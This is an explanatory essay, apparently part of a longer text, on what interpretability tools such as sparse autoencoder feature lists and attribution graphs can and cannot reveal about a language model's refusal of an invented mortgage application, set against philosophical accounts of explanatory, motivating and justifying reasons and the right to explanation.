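# What the features and circuits inside an AI model could tell a person about a decision made on them

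## A refused applicant and three meanings of "reason"

Interpretability research studies how the internal workings of a neural network produce its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical settings, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Even the developers usually cannot tell by inspecting a network why it gave one answer and not another. Over the past several years, researchers have built tools that partly explain how networks produce their answers. Some tools list features, which are patterns in the network's internal activity that tend to appear when the input contains something recognisable, such as a mention of debt. Others produce an attribution graph, a diagram showing how features influenced each other and the output for one input. Researchers also describe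 circuits, which are sets of connected parts that carry out the same computation across many inputs.

Neural networks can contribute to decisions about loans, jobs and medical care, and a person who is refused may ask for the reason. Whether a list of features or a diagram answers that request depends partly on what interpretability tools can find and partly on what the person means by "reason".

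### An invented application

This section uses an invented mortgage application with simple numbers. The applicant has a credit score of 610, on the American scale of 300 to 850. The loan would cover 92% of the home's value, so if the price fell by a little over 8%, the home would be worth less than the debt. The applicant has a steady job, and the file includes a note about two late payments. The lender's software turns these details into a few lines of text, adds an instruction to approve or deny, and passes the text to a language model, which must answer with a single letter, A for approve or B for deny.

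The model assigns each letter a score, 1.2 for A and 2.0 for B. The higher score wins, so the answer is a refusal. The difference between the two, 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8, is the decision margin, and a negative margin means refusal. A standard formula turns the scores into a probability of approval:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{1.2}}{e^{1.2}+e^{2.0}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.8}} \approx 0.31$$

The 31% is the probability of the letter A when A and B are the only permitted answers, not an estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. The margin is more convenient to use because changes to it are easy to compare. Raising it by more than 0.8 turns the refusal into an approval, while a rise of 0.5 brings the probability of A to about 43% and the applicant is still refused.

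The setup follows a real experiment. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England gave 1,500 matched pairs of synthetic mortgage applications to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a mid-sized language model whose weights Google has published. Each application listed a name, a credit score, an income, a loan amount, the loan as a share of the home's value, and a county. The researchers blocked every answer except A and B and compared the model's scores for the two. The model approved about 27% of the applications, and approved more often as credit scores rose. The average margin in favour of approval was negative at low credit scores and rose steadily from around 600, so a score of 610 would be near the start of that rise. The invented file adds the steady job and the late payments.

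Lenders do not usually decide mortgages this way. Much credit scoring uses simpler models that work on a table of numbers. The simplest is a scorecard that adds and subtracts points, and anyone who has the card can see what each entry contributed. Tripathy and Buckmann report that language models are not standard as standalone credit models, and such models typically predict less well than established methods when the data are already in a table. But language models can extract information from free text, like the note about late payments, and several research groups have proposed hybrids in which a language model supplies such information to a conventional model.

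Automation in a broader sense has gone further in hiring. *The Right to Explanation*, by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), describes recruitment in which algorithms find, screen and interview candidates, and no human is involved until the final stage. "Algorithm" there includes scored personality tests as well as neural networks, so the description doesn't establish how much of this work language models do. Features, attribution graphs and circuits apply only to the neural networks among these systems, and only where somebody has access to the network's internal activity.

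### From text to a score

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a list of numbers, several thousand long in a model of Gemma's size, and this list is the model's internal state at that point in the text. The state then passes through a series of layers, 48 in this version of Gemma, and each layer computes an update and adds it to the state. Part of the update brings in information from earlier tokens, and the rest comes from further computation on the state itself. By the end, the state at the last token contains information from the whole application, which is why Tripathy and Buckmann study that position.

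To score a letter, the model multiplies the final state, entry by entry, with a fixed list of numbers belonging to that letter, and adds up the results. If $h_0$ is the starting state at the last token, $u_1$ to $u_{48}$ are the updates, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the fixed lists for the two letters, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

$$\text{margin} = (w_A - w_B)\cdot(h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_{48})$$

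Because the updates add up, their contributions to the margin do too. An investigator can split the −0.8 into these contributions and find, say, that layer 30 contributed −0.3. This shows where in the model a push towards refusal occurred, but not yet what in the application it related to.

The natural next step would be to examine single neurons, the units inside a layer that each output one number. This usually reveals little, because a single neuron is often active on texts that have nothing obvious in common. A widely accepted explanation is that a network has to represent many more things than it has neurons, so it represents each one as a pattern across many neurons.

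A toy case with two neurons and three facts shows how this can work. Let the pair of outputs (1, 0) stand for late payments, (−0.5, 0.87) for self-employment and (−0.5, −0.87) for a large loan. Drawn on a flat sheet, these are three arrows pointing as far apart as possible. An observer who sees only the first neuron, at −0.5, cannot tell self-employment from a large loan, but the two outputs together distinguish them. When all three facts hold at once, the arrows cancel to (0, 0), which is also the output when none of them holds. Such a code works as long as few facts are present at a time, which is usually true of text because any one passage involves a tiny part of what a model can register.

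Researchers therefore look for directions, like the three arrows, instead of reading neurons one at a time. A feature is a direction that a separate, trained tool finds in the model's internal activity. A person or another model then looks at where the feature is active and what it promotes, and writes a short description as its label.

### Explaining, motivating, justifying

Even a complete account of where the −0.8 came from could leave the applicant dissatisfied, because "reason" has more than one meaning. *Reasons for Action* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016, revised by Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way in 2024) distinguishes three. An explanatory reason is anything that explains why something happened, including causes that nobody took into account. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acted on. A justifying reason, which philosophers more often call "normative",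 is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acted on it.

A single human decision can have a different reason in each of the three senses. Suppose a bank official argues with an applicant on the phone and is still irritated when opening the file, which is missing a form. The bank's rules require officials to request missing forms, and on other days this official does. Today the official treats the missing form as grounds for refusal and cites it in the refusal letter. A page of the file that the official never reads shows a debt so large that the bank's rules forbid the loan.

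The irritation is an explanatory reason because it explains why a missing form, which normally leads to a telephone call, led to a refusal. The official weighed the missing form, not the irritation, so the missing form is the motivating reason, though a poor one by the bank's own rules. The debt justifies the refusal but played no part in it. Alvarez makes the same point about emotion in the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, which she wrote alone, using Shakespeare's Othello. Jealousy helps to explain why Othello kills Desdemona, but his motivating reason is that she has been unfaithful, which he has been tricked into believing.

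Desdemona is faithful, so a motivating reason can be false. If the form had been in the file all along, stuck to the back of another page, the official would still have acted on its supposed absence. Philosophers disagree about whether to call such a falsehood a reason or only an apparent one. Either way, learning what moved the decision-maker can expose a mistake of fact to a refused applicant. A justification put together afterwards from the true contents of the file would hide that mistake.

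The letter does not prove that the official refused because of the missing form. Suppose the official had resolved to refuse before opening the file, and then searched it for a defect to mention. The letter would read the same, but the missing form would be a pretext. Donald Davidson built an influential argument on this possibility in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". In a passage reproduced in Speaks's (2004) lecture notes, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Davidson observes that someone can have a reason for an action and perform the action without that being why they did it. He argued that causation distinguishes the reason a person acted on from the reasons the person merely had. On this account, a reason is a pair of mental states, an attitude in favour of actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind, and the person acts for that reason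 only if the pair causes the action. As Speaks reads him, Davidson's main support for the causal claim is that no rival theory made good sense of the word "because".

Causing an action is not enough to make something a motivating reason for it. Davidson later described a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His want and belief caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go for a reason, or intentionally at all. Davidson's followers say that the cause must work "in the right way", but nobody has found an uncontroversial account of what that way is. The same difficulty applies to machines. An experiment that alters one part of a network and measures the change in the margin can establish a cause, but the climber's case suggests that this alone does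 not establish a motivating reason.

Most philosophers now reject the other half of Davidson's view, that motivating reasons are mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Othello deliberates about Desdemona and what she has done, not about his own beliefs. He is moved by what he believes rather than by his believing it. Only reasons of that kind could also be good reasons, since what counts in favour of an action is normally some fact about the world. On this view, the official's reason was the form itself, not a belief about it.

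Justifying reasons need a law, a policy or a moral principle to determine which considerations may count and how much. Most of these reasons count only to some extent. In the invented application, the steady job favors granting the loan and the late payments count against it, and inspecting the file alone will not show which should prevail. Philosophers also dispute whether a fact that the decision-maker never saw can justify a decision. Some hold that only facts within a person's view bear on what that person ought to do, so the undiscovered debt does not help justify the official's decision. Others count all the facts, and would conclude that the official did the right thing by luck and deserves no credit for it. The second usage is more convenient for a refused applicant because it separates the complaint that the decision was wrong from the complaint that someone made it badly.

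Two of the three meanings apply easily to the invented refusal. Something in the text and the weights produced the −0.8, so the refusal has an explanatory reason, though that reason may have nothing to do with creditworthiness. When Tripathy and Buckmann tried a version of Gemma that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, it approved every application, however risky. The score for A was always higher than the score for B, probably because A is the more common letter in the text on which Google had trained the model. That explains the approvals, but no lender would offer it as grounds for a loan. Whether there is a justifying reason depends on whether a score of 610, a 92% loan and two late payments warrant refusal under the standard that applies. That question is just as definite and hardly involves the model. The motivating meaning is harder to apply because it requires a decision-maker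 for whom some things count in favour of refusing, and a network may or may not be one.

### Why a refused person wants reasons

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) also uses the example of a refused mortgage. The applicant may want to understand the decision, to judge whether it was fair, or to find out what to change before applying again, and these aims call for different amounts of detail. Suppose the lender replies that the deciding factor was the lack of a long borrowing history. That may be enough for someone planning to apply again, but someone who suspects unfairness also needs to know why borrowing history matters to the lender. A long history may be evidence of responsible borrowing, or it may merely correlate with wealth, which is harder to defend as a basis for the decision.

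Vredenburgh uses such interests to argue for a right. She adopts the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account, in which rights limit the discretion of decision-makers. A right is justified only if an important and widely shared interest is under threat, the interest requires the protection, and the protection imposes a burden that people can reasonably accept. The interest she identifies is "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to put one's interests to those who make the rules, hold them to account for mistakes and unfairness, and plan one's conduct around the rules. This interest matters most in institutions that hold power over people who cannot realistically avoid them.

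Vredenburgh describes people who were not given an explanation. After Washington, D.C. introduced a statistical model for rating teachers in 2009, teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody who could tell them why. Kyle Behm, a young man with bipolar disorder, applied for a string of low-skilled service jobs that used personality tests, and every employer rejected him. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a parent with legal training, and Vredenburgh concludes that a scrap of evidence is not enough, because people need to know why an employer or lender treats a factor as relevant before they can contest its use.

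Her demand is nonetheless modest. Simple explanations risk leaving out what matters, only experts can understand detailed ones, and tailoring an explanation to each person would cost institutions too much. She proposes that decision-makers disclose their rules in general terms, along with the considerations that support them and information about what tends to bring about the results the rules reward. Free expert advisers would help people use all this. Even this proposal is disputed. Taylor doubts that opaque systems can supply the explanations people want from them, and *No right to an explanation*, an article in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that in most cases the right does not exist.

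The modest version implies that people usually don't need to know what happened inside a model when it decided their case. Vredenburgh borrows the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing the general rules that connect a system's inputs to its outputs and knowing how the system produced one particular output, and she holds that the general rules usually suffice. Her best example is an Australian programme that accused welfare recipients of owing money. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, which is plainly wrong for seasonal workers. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct their own cases without any record of how the software had handled them. She treats loans as a partial exception. Where people on low incomes depend on credit for something like an education, she argues, correcting mistakes in individual applications matters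 more, and lenders owe explanations closer to the individual case. A list of active features offers this kind of information, because it describes what happened inside the network on one application.

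## What a list of active features says about one decision

The usual tool for producing such a list is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train separately from the model they are studying. It rewrites the model's internal state at one layer as a sum of a few features plus a remainder. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

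Here $x$ is the internal state, and each $v_i$ is the direction of one feature, a list of numbers as long as $x$. The number $f_i(x)$ is that feature's activation on this input, which is zero for nearly all features. The list $b$ is the same for every input, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error term, the part of $x$ that the features and $b$ do not reproduce.

In the toy network with two neurons, the direction for late payments was (1, 0). If the internal state is (1.9, 0.1), an autoencoder might give late payments an activation of 2 and the other two features an activation of 0. The features then add up to (2, 0), and the error term is (−0.1, 0.1).

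To find the directions, researchers run the model on a large amount of text, collect its internal states, and adjust the autoencoder until it makes the following quantity small:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, meaning everything in the decomposition except the error term. The squared distance penalises inaccuracy, the sum of activations penalises using many features, and researchers choose $\lambda$ to set the balance between them. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the largest activations, say the top 40. Researchers also choose how many features the autoencoder has available, which is its dictionary size. In Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, range from 768 to 98,304 features, with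 about 35 to 44 active at a time on average. Nothing in the training objective refers to human concepts or to the model's decisions. Researchers hope that an economical description will also be a recognisable one, and often it is.

Features come out of training without names, and their labels usually summarise the excerpts on which they are most active. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), Tatsat and Shater of Barclays searched a public catalogue of labelled features for "credit risk" and found labels such as "financial terms related to banking and credit risk". They also tried labelling features by inserting a feature in place of a word and asking the model what the word meant. For one feature of Gemma-2B, the model's output described the credit or financial risk attached to an entity.

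### Activation and effect

A feature can be strongly active on an application and not affect the outcome. For example, a model reading a mortgage file will have active features for English text and for digits, but neither has to affect the margin between approval and denial.

Tatsat and Shater wrote sentences expressing bias about gender, marital status and ethnicity, and noted which features were highly active on them. For each of five short loan texts, they then calculated what share of the active features were in this group. The share was 41% for a text calling a single mother with irregular income high-risk, and 25% for a text that mentioned only income and debt. The share might help a bank catch prejudiced wording in its files, though they tested only five texts and the neutral one did not score very low. The experiment cannot show that bias changed a loan decision, because the researchers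 did not remove any of these features and check whether a decision changed.

To find a feature's effect, an investigator has to intervene. With $m$ standing for the decision margin, the effect of removing feature $i$ is

$$m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f_i=0)) - m(x)$$

The "do" means that the investigator leaves the application unchanged, sets this one activation to zero inside the model, and runs the remaining layers. In practice, this means subtracting $f_i v_i$ from the internal state once. If the margin rises from −0.8 to +0.1, the effect of removal is +0.9, so the feature had been contributing −0.9.

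Removing features one by one requires a fresh run of the later layers for each. A cheaper method uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the margin changes when an activation changes slightly:

$$m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f_i=0)) - m(x) \approx -f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

One backward calculation through the model gives this estimate for all features at once. The estimate assumes that the rate stays the same down to zero, which *SAGE* (2024) points out is not guaranteed. Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate in most of a small model, Pythia-70M, but too low in the earliest layers, where they got better results by measuring the gradient at ten points between the actual activation and its replacement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating features with large estimates as a shortlist to check by actually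 removing them.

Two features that are active at the same point in a text can differ greatly in effect. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, picked features whose directions promote a coherent group of words, and paired each with another feature of similar size that was active at the same point. Removing a chosen feature changed the score of the word most closely associated with it by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. Removing its partner changed the same score by 0.02 to 0.13. The comparison favours the chosen features, because the researchers measured the word that each one promotes. Still, someone who knew only that both features were active could not have predicted which would change that score more.

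### The invented refusal as a sum

Suppose an investigator takes the model that refused the invented applicant, whose address is in a village, and applies a sparse autoencoder to a middle layer at the last token of the application. To keep the example short, only four features are active. The investigator multiplies each feature's activation by its gradient to get that feature's contribution to the margin.

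| Component | Activation | Margin change per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | | +0.4 |
| "Late payments" | 3.0 | −0.30 | −0.9 |
| "High loan-to-value" | 1.5 | −0.40 | −0.6 |
| "Steady job" | 3.5 | +0.20 | +0.7 |
| "Rural place names" | 5.0 | −0.02 | −0.1 |
| Error term | | | −0.3 |
| **Decision margin** | | | **−0.8** |

The baseline is the margin when every feature and the error term are zero. "Loan-to-value" is the loan as a share of the home's value. The most active feature, "rural place names", contributes least, but a list in order of activation would put it first.

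If the contributions simply add, removing "late payments" brings the margin to −0.8 + 0.9 = +0.1, and the model approves. Removing "high loan-to-value" brings it only to −0.2, and the model still refuses. The applicant might receive a letter like this:

> Our software scored your application 0.8 points below the level needed for approval. Late payments lowered the score most (by 0.9), followed by the size of the loan relative to the home's value (by 0.6). Your steady job raised it (by 0.7). Without the late-payments signal, the score would have been just high enough. We cannot explain a further 0.3 points of the reduction.

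The letter has no line for the credit score of 610, although Tripathy and Buckmann found that Gemma's approvals depended on credit scores. The score's influence could be in the error term, spread over the labelled features, or in the baseline, because later layers can still bring in information from earlier tokens. In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders, the error term accounted for only 1–15% of the variation in internal states, yet deleting it from the model's main internal state severely disrupted performance on a grammar task. In the invented case, the error term is −0.3, three times the size of the +0.1 by which the application would have passed.

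The letter's last sentence describes only a model in which one activation is zero, not an applicant who always paid on time. Deleting the note from the file would change the activations of many features, so the new margin might not be +0.1.

The effects of actually removing features one at a time also need not add up to the effect of removing them together. Suppose a later layer subtracts 1.5 from the margin whether it detects one serious warning sign or two. If the file shows both late payments and a high loan-to-value ratio, removing either feature alone changes nothing, because the other still triggers the penalty. Removing both raises the margin by 1.5. If the layer instead required both signs, removing either one would raise the margin by 1.5, and so would removing both. Adding the separate effects gives 0 in the first case and 3.0 in the second, but the joint effect is 1.5 in both.

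An investigator can guard against this by removing features together as well as one at a time. Four features have 15 possible combinations, few enough to test them all. Forty features, a typical number for one internal state, have more than a trillion, so the investigator has to choose which to try.

### Labels that miss cases

The phrase "late payments" in the letter comes from a feature's label, and the excerpts used to write a label show only where the feature was active, not similar passages where it was inactive. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such gaps in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 excerpts on which it was active, asked a language model to write ten new passages of the same kind, and measured the share that activated the feature, which they called its sensitivity. Their main test used a dictionary of about a million features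 for Gemma 2 2B.

Most features did well. But among 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of how well a label fits, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations do not seem to explain the failures. Human raters who did not know where each passage came from judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating excerpts. The researchers had to leave out rare features and those that were not reliably active on shortened excerpts, which together made up 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries. The results therefore provide little evidence about features for unusual circumstances.

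Even a good feature could give similar applicants different explanations. If a "late payments" feature had a sensitivity of 0.9, then among 1,000 loan applicants with similar notes about late payments in their files, about 100 would receive a list without that feature. Their late payments may still have affected the model's decisions through other features or through the error term.

A feature can match its label less well when the wording or language changes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined a feature labelled as mentions of living rooms. In English it separated texts with the phrase "living room" from texts without it almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. On French translations it scored only 0.64, and it was not active on the French phrase. Labels can also be plainly wrong. A feature that distinguished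 Italian places from others with a score of 0.989 was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Liu and Deng also object that even an accurate summary of where a feature is active leaves out what the feature does. Without using example texts, they compare a feature's direction with the model's weights to see which words it promotes and how it affects the next layer's attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models promoted a coherent group of words, though the proportion depends on the researchers' thresholds. Other features strongly affected attention, which the researchers confirmed by removing those features. A feature labelled "late payments" might therefore have little direct effect on the margin and mainly cause the next layer to draw more heavily on the credit score. The label would be accurate,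 but the applicant would still misunderstand the feature's part in the refusal.

### One decision, several possible lists

Even with perfect labels, the list depends on which autoencoder the investigator used. A general feature in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded plain text. If a larger dictionary split "late payments" (−0.9) into "late card payments" (−0.5) and "late rent" (−0.4), removing either would leave the invented application refused, at −0.3 or −0.4. The largest negative entry would be the loan-to-value ratio. The model and its decision would not change, but the letter could no longer name one factor whose removal leads to approval.

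An investigator can repair a split by grouping related features and adding their contributions, but absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell the word. A separate feature for "short" was active instead. Its direction pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", but it was about five times as active as the general feature usually was, so it supplied a similar amount of that information. Removing it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer about the first letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

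Absorption happens because the autoencoder is trained to use few features. The word "short" starts with S, so an accurate description would need two active features, one for the word and one for the first letter. The autoencoder can use only one by building the first-letter information into the "short" feature and leaving the general "starts with S" feature off. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in an artificial setting with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only in the presence of another. They then found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested. It was more frequent in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features.

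First letters were chosen because the right answer is never in doubt, and the rates may not carry over to lending. But the cause is present wherever one concept implies another. A dictionary might contain a general feature for "trouble repaying debts" and a specific one for "bankruptcy". The general feature could then be active for an applicant with two late payments and inactive for one who went bankrupt. Someone who compared the applicants on that feature alone would conclude that the bankrupt applicant had the better record. For the same reason, an auditor who finds a feature for a protected trait inactive cannot infer that the model has no information about the trait.

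Leask and colleagues asked whether a large enough dictionary would produce one correct list. They first moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size. One was for the phrase "make sure". On text where this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's. So a concept missing from a dictionary tends to end up in the error term, which could be why the credit score is there in the invented case.

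Larger dictionaries are more complete, but some of their features are combinations of simpler ones. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. Training favours this arrangement because it pushes for few active features. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It described each direction with about four of its own features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. As a check, they gave a language model the labels of the components and asked which of five features they came from. It chose correctly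 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions.

In the mortgage case, a dictionary of this kind might have a single feature for "late payments on a large loan", contributing −1.5. Removing it would raise the margin to +0.7, a comfortable approval. But the applicant would not learn that late payments alone were enough to change the decision.

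The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the random numbers from which its training began, as well as its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in those numbers. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. This may matter less in practice than the figure suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features which reappear across runs carry most of the information relevant to the model's predictions, while the rest have weak individual effects and mostly respond to superficial details of the text. A feature that contributes −0.9 is therefore more likely to reappear in another autoencoder than "rural place names",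 which contributes −0.1.

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task. That is sensible for research, but a lender that does the same can choose among several accounts of the same refusal. An investigator working for the applicant would want results from more than one dictionary, and would want to rely mainly on the contributions that appear in all of them.

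### Results from text classifiers and finance models

Researchers have used feature lists on several models that sort texts into categories, a task close to the choice between A and B. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a viewer for such lists. For each feature, the viewer shows example texts, the classifier's mistakes on texts where the feature is active, and how the predicted probabilities vary with the feature's activation. This helps users find groups of texts that the model handles badly. But if the probabilities vary with a feature's activation, that doesn't prove that the feature affects them, since both may depend on something else in the text.

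Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether features are a good basis for detecting things. They collected 113 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and trained simple classifiers on a model's internal states. Some classifiers used only a selection of features, and others used the unprocessed state. Adding the feature-based classifiers to the available methods did not improve average accuracy, even when training data were scarce or partly mislabelled. This result is evidence against assuming that a dictionary has isolated the concepts that matter for a given task, though its features may still be useful as explanations.

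Tatsat and Shater used features of Gemma-2B to predict from news headlines whether a stock would rise or fall. They trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits, on those features' activations, and features for financial terms and ticker symbols were the most useful. The tree is easy to read, but it is a new model built on Gemma's features, so its splits explain its own predictions, not any decision by Gemma.

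In another experiment, the researchers did intervene on a feature. They asked Gemma-2B to rate financial statements on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, then repeated the task while artificially strengthening the "credit risk" feature. The number of "very positive" statements the model rated correctly rose from 654 to 953, so the feature can influence a financial judgement. The experiment doesn't show how much the feature contributed to the original ratings. To measure that, the researchers would have had to remove the feature.

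In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) did remove features. They worked with seven language models, from 110 million to 8 billion weights, on four tasks: sorting news by topic, judging film reviews, and detecting offensive language and sentiment in tweets. They compared three methods, each of which described a model's internal state with 20 concepts. Their own method, ClassifSAE, trains a sparse autoencoder together with a small classifier that has to reproduce the model's answers from those concepts, which pushes the autoencoder towards features relevant to the task. The other two were an ordinary sparse autoencoder and HI-Concept, an earlier method that trains its concepts to have large effects.

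| Method | Predictions unchanged when concepts replace the state | Labels that flip when one active concept is removed | Similarity of texts sharing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 89–98% | 2–16% | 0.06–0.31 |
| ClassifSAE | 96–98% | 10–18% | 0.35–0.47 |
| HI-Concept | 98–100% | 7–34% | 0.06–0.20 |

The ranges cover the seven models, with results averaged over the four tasks. The last column is a standardised score. Higher values mean that the texts on which a concept is active are more alike, which should make the concept easier to name. The concepts found by HI-Concept had the largest effects on most of the models but were harder to name. A concept would help in a letter to an applicant only if it affected the decision and a person could describe it.

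Le Bail and colleagues measure how often removing a concept flips the label, counting only texts where the concept is active. Averaging over all texts would hide rare but powerful concepts. If a concept is active in 1% of texts and decides half of those, removing it flips only 0.5% of all labels, but for a person whose application is in that 1%, there is an even chance that the concept was decisive. With ClassifSAE, removing an active concept left the label unchanged at least 82% of the time on average. If mortgage models behave similarly, many refusals, unlike the invented one, will have no single feature whose removal turns the answer into an approval.

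## What an attribution graph says about one decision

A list of features comes from a single layer, so it can show that "late payments" counted heavily against the applicant, but not how the model used that information to reach its answer. An attribution graph fills in some of the steps. Its nodes are features from every layer, the tokens of the text, and the model's final scores. Each arrow between nodes, called an edge, has a number for how much one node raised or lowered another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set out a method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that later studies have adopted.

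### Building the graph

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a block of neurons, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token separately. Because single neurons are hard to interpret, Ameisen and colleagues begin by training a substitute for all the MLPs, which they call a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an internal state. A transcoder has to imitate a computation instead, predicting what comes out of the MLPs from what goes in, with as few active features as possible:

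$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the internal state at layer $\ell$, and the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ turn it into feature activations $a^{\ell}$. JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the MLP's output by summing contributions from the features at layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers, hence "cross-layer".

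Letting a feature contribute to many layers makes the graph shorter. Models often repeat a signal from layer to layer, which keeps it strong. On an analogy about capitals and countries, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version put them all in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but only the longer one showed that features for Copenhagen and Denmark had reinforced each other along the way.

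The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Training a transcoder takes a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once because the same transcoder can be used for every input. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for an open model with 9 billion weights takes about 3,800 hours on a single high-end chip.

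When the researchers replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the transcoder, its preferred next token matched the original's on only half of a set of test texts that excluded the easy ones. A substitute that might have approved a loan can't explain why the original refused it, so the researchers next adapt the substitute to one input. They run the original model on that text and record its attention pattern, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier token. They hold this pattern fixed, along with the rescaling factors inside the model. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, they add the difference back as an error node, the graph's version of the error term. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the original's scores on this text, so the match is no evidence that it reaches those scores in the same way.

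With attention and rescaling fixed, only multiplication by constants and addition lie between one feature and the next. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is therefore

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the fixed weight connecting them. The edges into a feature add up to its input, and the feature is active if that sum exceeds its threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to an error node stops there.

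Even a short text can produce a graph with millions of edges, most of which hardly matter. To prune it, the researchers ignore the signs of the edges, scale each node's incoming edges to sum to one, and add up the strength of all paths from each node to the output. They then drop the nodes with the least influence. For a prompt where the model had to complete an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes.

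Two scores measure how much a graph accounts for. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence that reaches the output from the text, not from error nodes. A representative graph from the 10-million-feature transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. That gap is about what one would expect from errors at each step, since if every step accounts for 80% of its input, a two-step path accounts for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness was almost as high, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37 because the paths were longer.

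Pruning lowers completeness further because the removed nodes count as errors. The acronym graph had a completeness of 0.70 with 55 nodes. It would have been 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.58 with 27.

People then group features by hand. In another acronym prompt, three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different contexts. The researchers merged them into one group because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym. They tried several automatic grouping methods, but none covered every case they needed.

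The graph is a hypothesis about the copy, so the last step is to test it on the real model. Researchers suppress a group of features in that model and check whether the later groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

### The invented refusal as a graph

Suppose the four features from the earlier list keep their activations and their total contributions to the decision margin for the refused mortgage applicant. The graph adds a feature from a later layer, labeled "unreliable borrower".

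| From | To | Activation × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Late payments" | "Unreliable borrower" | 3.0 × 0.6 | +1.8 |
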